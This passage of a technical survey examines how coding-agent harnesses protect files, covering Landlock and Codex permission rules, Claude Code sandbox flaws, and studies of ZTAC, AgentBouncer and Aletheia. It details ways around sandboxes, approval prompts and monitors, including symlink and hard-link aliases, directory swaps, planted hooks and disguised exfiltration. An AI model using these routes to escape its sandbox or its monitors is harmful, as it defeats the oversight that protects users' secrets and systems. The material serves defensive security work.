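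A program adds a Landlock rule by opening a directory and passing the open directory to the kernel, so the rule is tied to the directory itself rather than to a path string. If that directory also appears at a second mount point, the same rule applies there.

To decide whether a program may use a file, the kernel looks at the rules on the file and on every directory above it, and adds up what they grant. Let G(x) be the set of rights that a ruleset grants on x:

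```
rights on file f = G(f) ∪ G(its directory) ∪ ... ∪ G(/)
```

Suppose Ana wants the agent to read and write everything in her shop except .env. She grants both rights on /home/ana/shop and none on .env:

| Place | Rights granted there | Resulting rights |
|---|---|---|
| /home/ana/shop | Read, write | Read, write |
| /home/ana/shop/src/cart.js | None | Read, write |
| /home/ana/shop/.env | None | Read, write |

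Adding an empty set to a union doesn't change it, so the kernel treats .env exactly like cart.js. Suess (2025), in *[PATCH 0/3] Implement LANDLOCK_ADD_RULE_NO_INHERIT*, gives an example in which one rule allows reading and writing in a directory and another allows only reading in a directory inside it. The inner directory still gets both rights.

A developer of ALT Linux packages had run into this problem. Test scripts sometimes changed finished files by accident, and the developer wanted to protect the directory holding those files, which was inside a temporary directory where the scripts needed write access. Salaün (2024), Landlock's author, confirmed that one ruleset couldn't do this, because the kernel combines all the rules in a ruleset with "or". Salaün added that a program can apply a second ruleset, which can only restrict it further.

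A second ruleset can exclude .env by granting access separately to every other item in /home/ana/shop, including src, docs and README.txt. It must not grant anything on /home/ana/shop itself or any directory above it, since .env would inherit those rights. This ruleset fails closed, so if Ana later added a directory called tests, the agent couldn't use it until she added a rule.

Suess proposed a new kind of rule that would make the kernel ignore the rights a file or directory inherits from the directories above it. The eighth version of the proposal, *[PATCH v8 00/10] Implement LANDLOCK_ADD_RULE_NO_INHERIT*, dates from May 2026 and gives the example of a sandbox that can write in a user's home directory but not to the login keys there. The rule would also prevent a program from renaming, moving or removing the protected item or the directories above it, because the program could otherwise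 move the item to a place with looser rules.

### Denied reads in Codex

Users of OpenAI's Codex also want to exclude files from a workspace they have opened. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles that set each path to read, write or deny. When two entries overlap, the narrower path takes precedence, and if both name the same path, deny takes precedence. Ana could make her workspace writable and deny .env inside it. She could also deny her Documents folder and reopen one project within it, which Claude Code's permission rules don't allow.

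Codex enforces these profiles with Seatbelt on Macs and bubblewrap on Linux, falling back to Landlock on Linux systems where bubblewrap can't run properly. Landlock can't express most exceptions, so Codex refuses to run a command if the fallback can't enforce the user's profile. On a Mac, it also refuses to run a command that it can't sandbox. Claude Code by default runs the command without a sandbox, so Codex's default is safer for someone who relies on a rule that denies reads.

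On Linux, a mount covers a particular file, not a pattern such as "every file ending in .env". Codex therefore searches the workspace for matching files before it starts the sandbox, then covers each one it finds. The user can limit how many levels of directories it searches, which saves time in a large project. Vaughan, in *Codex CLI Filesystem Security*, dates these patterns to version 0.125 in April 2026 and warns that a low limit misses secrets deeper in the tree. A secret can therefore be left unprotected even though it matches a pattern in the denylist.

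Exceptions can also get lost when a program translates a policy from one format to another. Bolin writes in *linux-sandbox* that Codex had a format that could express denied paths inside a writable workspace, but the code that built the mounts still used an older one, so bubblewrap could expose files that the policy blocked. Bolin changed the code to read the newer format directly.

On Windows, the stronger of Codex's two sandboxes can run commands under separate user accounts with fewer rights, so Windows checks the permissions attached to the files. Howard and LeBlanc recommended leaving access decisions to the operating system in this way. The weaker sandbox can't enforce every exception, and Codex refuses profiles that this sandbox can't handle.

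Codex's profiles don't cover MCP servers, and neither does Claude Code's sandbox. Vaughan points out that an MCP server could read a denied file on the agent's behalf, and recommends that companies allow only servers on an approved list.

### Two flaws in Claude Code's sandbox

Two published flaws show how a sandbox can fail when it relies on a file's name, one because of a symbolic link and the other because the file did not exist yet. The official records, NVD's *CVE-2026-39861 Detail* and MITRE's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), give the same causes and fixed versions as GitHub's advisories.

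| | CVE-2026-39861 | CVE-2026-25725 |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub identifier | GHSA-vp62-r36r-9xqp | GHSA-ff64-7w26-62rf |
| Cause | A link out of the workspace | A missing settings file |
| Affected versions | Before 2.1.64 | Before 2.1.2 |
| Published | April 20, 2026 | February 6, 2026 |
| CVSS 4.0 score | 7.7, high | 7.7, high |
| CVSS 3.1 score | 10.0, critical | 10.0, critical |

The version 4.0 scores come from GitHub. Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) attributes the second flaw's 10.0 to NVD. Under the 4.0 ratings, an attack needs certain conditions and some user participation, but under the 3.1 ratings it needs neither. Even the lower scores are far above the 2.3 GitHub gave Claude Code's symlink flaws in deny rules. Those flaws mainly exposed a file, whereas either of these two could let an attacker's code run outside the sandbox.

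In the link flaw described earlier among the workspace boundaries, Claude Code could write through a link that a sandboxed command had created. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-vp62-r36r-9xqp* (2026), neither Claude Code nor the command could have made that write alone, and an attacker also had to get untrusted text into the agent's context.

The sandbox identified the file by its real location, while the harness used its apparent name. Roy similarly concluded that permission rules and sandboxes each cover some routes but don't combine into one complete check. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) describes a later flaw, published on July 24, that also involved names. Claude Code allowed a worktree, an extra working copy of a Git project, to be named ".git", which Git reserves for its own data. This could let code run outside the Mac sandbox.

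The missing-file flaw affected bubblewrap. Claude Code keeps hooks in its settings files, and hooks run outside the sandbox, so a sandboxed command must not be able to edit those files. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-ff64-7w26-62rf* (2026), Claude Code protected one settings file explicitly but left .claude/settings.json unprotected if it didn't exist at startup. Malicious code in the sandbox could create the file and add hooks that would run with the user's full rights after a restart. MITRE's record, which includes CISA's assessment from the day of publication, lists no exploitation.

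A mount can only cover something that exists, so a missing file is hard to protect. Ana's harness had the same problem with .ENV, which has no inode until someone creates it. Anthropic now describes a workaround in which Claude Code puts an empty, read-only placeholder where the missing file would be while a sandboxed command runs, then removes it. If the session is killed first, the placeholder remains, and Claude Code can't save new permission choices in that file until the user deletes it.

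## A controlled comparison of allowlists, sandboxes and checks on the file itself

Published flaws show how particular products failed, but not which design best resists the same attacks. In October 2026, Commey compared designs by running 74 scripted attacks against five configurations of an agent's tools. One was a prototype called ZTAC (Zero-Trust Agent Cells), which bases its decision on the file a request will actually open. Of the 74 attacks, 66 succeeded against a tool allowlist, 56 against the same allowlist with a sandbox around commands, and 2 against ZTAC, which held another 14 for a human to review.

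### The attacker and the scoring

Commey assumes that the attacker already controls the whole agent, including the program that runs the model, and knows the policy. The attacker may also have planted links and Git files in the workspace. Commey trusts the kernel and its sandbox, the person who writes the policy, and the reviewer who answers approval requests.

Scripts, not a language model, sent the agent's requests, so an attack failed only when a defence stopped it, not because a model ignored the planted text. The results therefore don't measure how often planted text would lead a real agent to make these requests.

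The test workspace held a small Python project with a .env file containing a database password and an access key. A second agent's workspace and a home directory with a login key were outside it. Every secret was a unique string, and local servers recorded whatever reached them. After each attack, a checking program looked for real effects, such as a secret in a reply or a server's log, or a changed file outside the workspace. It did not rely on the defence's own reports. Eight attacks left a file for the developer's own tools to run later. In three of these, the checking program ran the tool as the developer would. The other five involved editor tasks or agent hooks, which need an interactive editor, so the program only checked that the file contained the attacker's instructions.

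| Configuration | Check on requests | Confinement |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access | None | None |
| Tool allowlist | Relative paths without "..", listed Git commands, listed servers | None |
| Allowlist and sandbox | The same | Commands can read anything, but write only to the workspace and a temporary directory, with no network |
| ZTAC without its agent sandbox | Policy applied to the resolved file | Commands only |
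| ZTAC | The same | Commands and the agent itself |

### Where the losses came from

The next table shows how many attacks succeeded. For ZTAC, the number in brackets is how many more were waiting for a reviewer, who never answered in these runs.

| Kind of attack | Total | Allowlist | Allowlist and sandbox | ZTAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 (5) |
| Running programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 (2) |
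| Files left for other tools | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 (5) |
| Network | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 (1) |
| Forged or repeated requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Misused approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Bypassing the tools | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 (1) |
| All | 74 | 66 | 56 | 2 (14) |

Direct access lost to all 74, which confirms that each attack works when nothing defends against it.

In the file-system group, the allowlist's text check stopped four requests that used an absolute path or "..". The sandbox stopped four more, which all used Git to run code. Seven requests got past both. Three followed a symbolic link out of the workspace, and four read .env, once under its own name and three times under an alias. The sandbox didn't stop these because it confined only commands, and the agent was using its file tools. ZTAC blocked the three links and held the four reads.

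The totals overstate ZTAC's advantage, though. The last three groups contain 21 attacks that test protections the two allowlist configurations don't have, such as signed requests and a confined agent process, and both configurations failed to stop all 21. The gap is still very large without those attacks. Of the remaining 53, the allowlist failed to stop 45, the allowlist with a sandbox failed to stop 35, and ZTAC failed to stop 2 and held 13. The ten attempts to bypass the tools also require an attacker to control the program around the model, which planted text alone would not normally make possible.

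Both attacks that beat ZTAC sent a disguised secret to a server that the policy allowed the agent to contact, and neither involved a file name. Commey included them to show the limits of ZTAC's protection.

Ten of the 74 cases reproduce the mechanism of incidents disclosed in 2025 and 2026, including GhostApproval, the symbolic-link flaw that Wiz found in six assistants. The allowlist stopped none of the ten, and the allowlist with a sandbox failed to stop six. ZTAC blocked seven and held three. Commey ran these cases against the test setup, not the affected products.

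### From the requested name to the opened file

ZTAC puts a separate program, the broker, between the agent and the disk. The agent can't open even its own workspace files directly, so it has to send the broker a request. If r is the requested path, the broker handles a read like this:

```
t = the path that r resolves to      must lie inside the workspace
match the rules against t            ignoring letter case
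i = device and inode number of t     hold if the file has several names
f = the file reached by walking to t fail at any symbolic link
compare the inode of f with i        refuse if they differ
```

The broker first resolves the path the way the kernel would, following any links. If the last part doesn't exist yet, as with a new file, the broker keeps the requested spelling, so the second step ignores case.

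In the third step, the broker records which file it has checked. It also reads the link count, and if the file has more than one name, it holds the read for approval. The last two steps make sure the file the broker opens is the one it recorded.

Ana's project shows what each step contributes. Her .env has a hard link, CHANGELOG.txt, so both names show a count of 2:

| Request | Resolved path | Does a rule match? | Link count | Result |
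|---|---|---|---|---|
| .env | .env | Yes | 2 | Held |
| .ENV | .env | Yes | 2 | Held |
| config.txt | .env | Yes | 2 | Held |
| CHANGELOG.txt | CHANGELOG.txt | No | 2 | Held |
| README.txt | README.txt | No | 1 | Read |

When the agent asks for config.txt, the reviewer sees a request to read .env, the kind of information Wiz wanted in approval prompts. For CHANGELOG.txt, the broker can detect that the file has another name but not what that name is, so the reviewer has less information.

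An approval covers one request for one resolved file, expires after ten minutes and works once. If someone points config.txt at a different file in the meantime, the approval no longer matches.

Programs that the agent starts don't go through these steps, so the broker translates the same rules into a Seatbelt profile for them. The profile also stops a program from giving a protected file a new name. It can't recognise a hard link that already exists, so the broker refuses to start any program while any file in the workspace has more than one link. Harmless hard links trigger this refusal too, and searching for hard links takes longer as the project grows.

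### Closing the gap between checking and opening

*Atomicity for Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that use web browsers, describes the general remedy for check-to-use gaps. A program should get a handle to the object as early as possible and use that handle for everything else, because later changes to names can't redirect the handle to a different object.

ZTAC's fourth step applies this to directories. The broker opens the workspace directory, then opens each remaining part of the path relative to the directory it just opened. If another process has replaced one of those directories with a symbolic link since the check, this walk fails. The walk alone would not detect that the checked file had been replaced with another ordinary file of the same name, since no link is involved, but the new file has a different inode and fails the fifth step.

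Most systems have an option to open a file without following links, but according to the Linux manual page *openat2(2)*, the usual option applies only to the last part of the path. An early version of ZTAC relied on that option and was vulnerable to the directory swap that the walk now prevents.

ZTAC has a second protection against such swaps. Programs that the agent starts can't create other processes, so nothing they leave behind is running when the broker handles the next request. Commey tested a directory swap ten times with each combination:

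| Walk through directories | Ban on new processes | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0 of 10 |
| No | Yes | 0 of 10 |
| Yes | No | 0 of 10 |
| No | No | 10 of 10 |

Either protection was enough on its own, and without them the swap worked every time. The trials covered only this one kind of swap.

Writes are less well protected than reads. The broker writes the new contents to a temporary file, checks the target's directory entry, and renames the temporary file over the target. This replaces a symbolic link instead of writing through it. But the check and the rename are separate operations, and they are safe only because the broker handles one request at a time and none of the agent's programs is running. Commey points out that the developer's editor, which runs outside ZTAC, could still change the workspace between the check and the rename.

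Other developers can get much of this from the operating system. Since version 5.6, Linux has been able to open a file on the condition that the path never leaves a given directory, never passes through a symbolic link, or never crosses a mount point. The kernel checks the condition during the lookup, so the program doesn't rely on an earlier check that may be out of date. The manual warns against refusing all links or mounts without a security reason, because both are common on ordinary systems. A Go design proposal notes that macOS also has an option to refuse links anywhere in a path, and suggests imitating it on other systems by opening one directory at a time.

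Go's standard library has included os.Root since release 1.24. *Traversal-resistant file APIs* (Neil, 2025) describes how it holds a directory open and refuses any path that would leave it. Links that stay inside the directory still work, so os.Root is less disruptive than a ban on links. It doesn't stop paths from crossing mount points, on the reasoning that only an administrator can create them. One platform lacks the necessary system call, so the gap between checking a path and opening it remains there.

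os.Root has had naming errors of its own. Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2026) of July 7 describes a flaw on Unix systems, CVE-2026-39822, in which one way of writing a path made os.Root follow a final symbolic link out of its directory. It affected versions before 1.25.12, versions 1.26.0 to 1.26.4, and early test releases of 1.27. OSV's *CVE-2026-39822* (2026) rates it 7.8, high. OSV's *GO-2026-4864* (2026) describes another flaw, a small check-to-use gap when a program changes a file's access rights on Linux. Go's code had asked the kernel not to follow links, but that system call silently ignores the request. Using a standard library is still better than writing the check again for each product, since one update then fixes every program built with it.

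These tools enforce a boundary around a directory. They would have helped the MCP server and the assistants that wrote through links, but they don't protect .env from an agent working in the same directory, and they allow access through a hard link inside the boundary. To cover those cases, a harness needs rules about particular files and a check like ZTAC's on the file it has opened.

### Twenty-six rules inside a permitted workspace

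ZTAC's rules about particular files are a denylist. The broker allows any path in the workspace that no rule matches, and the default policy has 26 rules. Some cover likely credential files, such as .env and private keys. Others cover Git's directory and files that other programs will later run or follow, such as shell scripts and editor settings. Most of them require approval instead of refusing outright.

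All the configurations except direct access try to keep the agent's file requests inside the workspace, and ZTAC adds a denylist within it. The two allowlist configurations allowed a plain read of .env because they had no rule about that file, and even a simple deny rule would presumably have improved their results. The experiment therefore doesn't show a denylist outperforming an allowlist.

ZTAC also has the usual weakness of a denylist. Suppose Ana moves her database password to a file whose name no rule covers. The broker will resolve the path correctly, confirm the inode and return the password. Commey says the list of files that other tools run needs the same maintenance as the list of credential files, because a new tool may run a file that nobody has listed.

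To find out which parts of ZTAC mattered, Commey removed defences and ran the attacks again. When the broker matched its rules against the requested name instead of the resolved file, five more attacks succeeded. Three read .env through a symbolic or hard link, one changed editor settings through a linked directory, and one reused an approval after a link had changed its target. The request for .ENV was still held because the rules ignored case. This is the most useful result for anyone writing deny rules, because both runs used the same rules and differed only in the string the rules were compared with.

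Removing the approval requirement let 18 more attacks through, the most of any change. Removing the path rules from the sandbox around programs let seven more through. Resolving a path correctly achieves little unless there is a rule for what to do with the result.

### Seven naming errors in a system built to prevent them

While writing the attacks and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC that the existing tests had missed. One was an ordinary bug that broke a Git command. In the other seven, a check relied on one thing and something else took effect:

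| Part of ZTAC | What the check relied on | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Approval to read a file | The path in the request | A link that later led elsewhere |
| Approval to record changes in Git | The text of the request | Changes added after the approval |
| Opening a file | The resolved path | A directory replaced after the check |
| Rules for a protected directory | The paths below it | The directory itself getting a new name |
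| Rules for a new file | The requested capitals | Programs that ignore case |
| Sandbox profile | A file name, taken as plain text | Characters with a meaning in the profile |
| Programs reading files | One of the file's names | An existing hard link |

Commey notes that each error was in a check that the design treated as internal. For instance, the resolved path had already passed a check, so the code that opened the file used it without checking it again.

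Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, independently lists two of the same problems after building a different harness. A sandbox profile identifies files by path, so a hard link made earlier can still give access to a denied file. A rule that denies a path must also block renaming of the directories above it. Joshi marks both points as believed but not fully tested.

Commey fixed all eight before the final run and added a test for each, most of them to the attack suite. Commey had therefore already repaired ZTAC to stop some of the 74 attacks, so the score of 2 is best read as a result on a suite partly known in advance. Commey does not claim that the suite is complete, and reports that extending it kept turning up new aliases.

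### What the protection cost

Commey also gave each configuration 46 ordinary operations, such as editing files, running tests and recording changes in Git. The two allowlist configurations completed all of them without asking for approval. ZTAC completed 43 and asked for approval eight times. The three it could not complete were starting a subprocess, creating a virtual environment (a project's private copy of Python and its packages), and reading .env from a Python program.

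Longer jobs failed more often under ZTAC, which finished four of seven workflows, while the allowlists finished all seven. One failed workflow needed a virtual environment, which the denylist protects because an editor may run the Python inside it. Another was a build that starts other programs. Many build tools do this, so it could be a serious obstacle in a larger project. The third used a Git shortcut that records every changed file at once, which ZTAC refuses because the reviewer might approve one version and get another.

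Speed is much less of a problem. A request that does no work takes about 4 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent authenticating the request and saving a record to disk. Programs took 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer with ZTAC than without it.

The simulated reviewer in these tests approved everything. A human reviewer who did the same would also have approved requests among the 14 that ZTAC held during the attacks, including the reads of .env. Commey did not study how accurately people answer such prompts or how quickly they tire of them.

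Commey ran the experiment alone, on one small project and only on a Mac. There is no Linux version yet, partly because Landlock can't leave one file out of a permitted directory. The sandbox in the comparison only approximates commercial ones, and it did not apply path rules. Claude Code's sandbox applies the user's Read deny rules, so a developer who had denied .env would probably have lost less than the 56 suggests. Commey published the code, the attacks and the raw results, so others can check the comparison or replace the approximation with a real product.

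### AgentBouncer: does this task need this file?

ZTAC applies the same rules whatever the agent is doing. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) instead uses a second language model to judge whether the current task calls for a particular access. It intercepts system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, before they are carried out. It therefore monitors what a script does with files, even when the command that started the script looked harmless.

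The second model receives the user's task, the agent's current tool call and stated reason for it, and the file or network request. It refuses unsafe requests, however necessary they seem, and allows safe ones that are clearly needed. A less obvious need requires greater confidence that the access is safe. For example, an agent may edit the file that holds the user's command-line settings if asked to change those settings, but not if asked to correct a README.

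An average task produced 28,167 requests, so asking a model about each one would be far too slow. A fixed list of 60 permitted kinds of access settled about 97 percent of them, and reusing earlier decisions settled most of the rest, leaving fewer than eight per task for the model.

Joos and Pradel combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of getting the agent to act on them, which made 340 attacks, and hid them in real bug-fixing tasks. Their results were:

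| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved when not under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.41% | 71.47% |
| Hand-written rules from an earlier system | 28.82% | 63.53% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.59% | 72.94% |
| AgentBouncer's fixed list alone | 0% | 8.24% |

AgentBouncer caused 0.25 percent of harmless tool calls to fail and added 47 seconds and $0.0036 to each task. These figures can't be compared with Commey's, because Commey used different attacks, most of which assume a more powerful attacker.

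The last row shows the risk of a strict allowlist. The fixed list stopped every attack, but it also blocked every attempt to save a change to the project, and the agent solved only a few tasks, by submitting a fix without editing the files. However, this was a general list that didn't permit writing to the project, so it is stricter than anything Ana would write for herself. Joos and Pradel accept that a fixed policy may be enough for tasks that follow a known pattern.

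Most of the 36 successful attacks made requests that didn't look harmful on their own, such as reading a file that might or might not be sensitive. Two succeeded because of a remembered decision. In one, the model had allowed a harmless read and extended the permission to a whole system directory, which also covered the file the attacker wanted. A remembered decision also leaves a check-to-use gap for the rest of the session. If someone changes a script after the model has allowed it to run, the new version can still run, although anything it tries to open or contact needs its own decision.

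### Aletheia: is the permission wider than the task?

*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests permissions by removing them. It examines the instruction files that many projects contain for coding agents, which a stranger may have written. Such a file might tell the agent to upload an archive before it starts work. Aletheia uses a language model to translate the instructions into separate permissions, such as reading the archive, running the upload program and contacting a server.

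It then runs the task once with every permission and once more for each permission with that one removed. The agent sees the same instructions each time. If C is the full set of permissions and p is the one removed, then:

```
p is unnecessary if   the result under C passes the tests
                AND   the result under C without p passes the tests
                AND   C without p really allows less than C
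```

The third condition deals with permissions that overlap under different names. Removing permission to read one file changes nothing if the agent can still read the directory that contains it, so a successful run would prove nothing about that file. Two names can also refer to the same file. Aletheia therefore compares the resources that the permissions cover, not their wording.

Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious instruction files in the test and 3 of 85 harmless ones, at an average of 44 seconds and $0.22 per file. But every run used the same model and the same small task, renaming one function in a Python program. That task obviously doesn't require uploading anything. It doesn't require publishing anything either, so instructions for publishing a finished program would look just as suspicious. Shi and colleagues note that an unnecessary permission is not proof of bad intent.

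The method could help Ana shorten an allowlist by showing which directories the agent can do without on a typical task. It is less useful for a denylist. If a run succeeds without access to .env, she learns that she can safely deny the file, but not how many other names the file has. The method also tests each permission separately. The agent may still need one of two directories that each proved unnecessary alone, so she would have to rerun the task without either before removing both.
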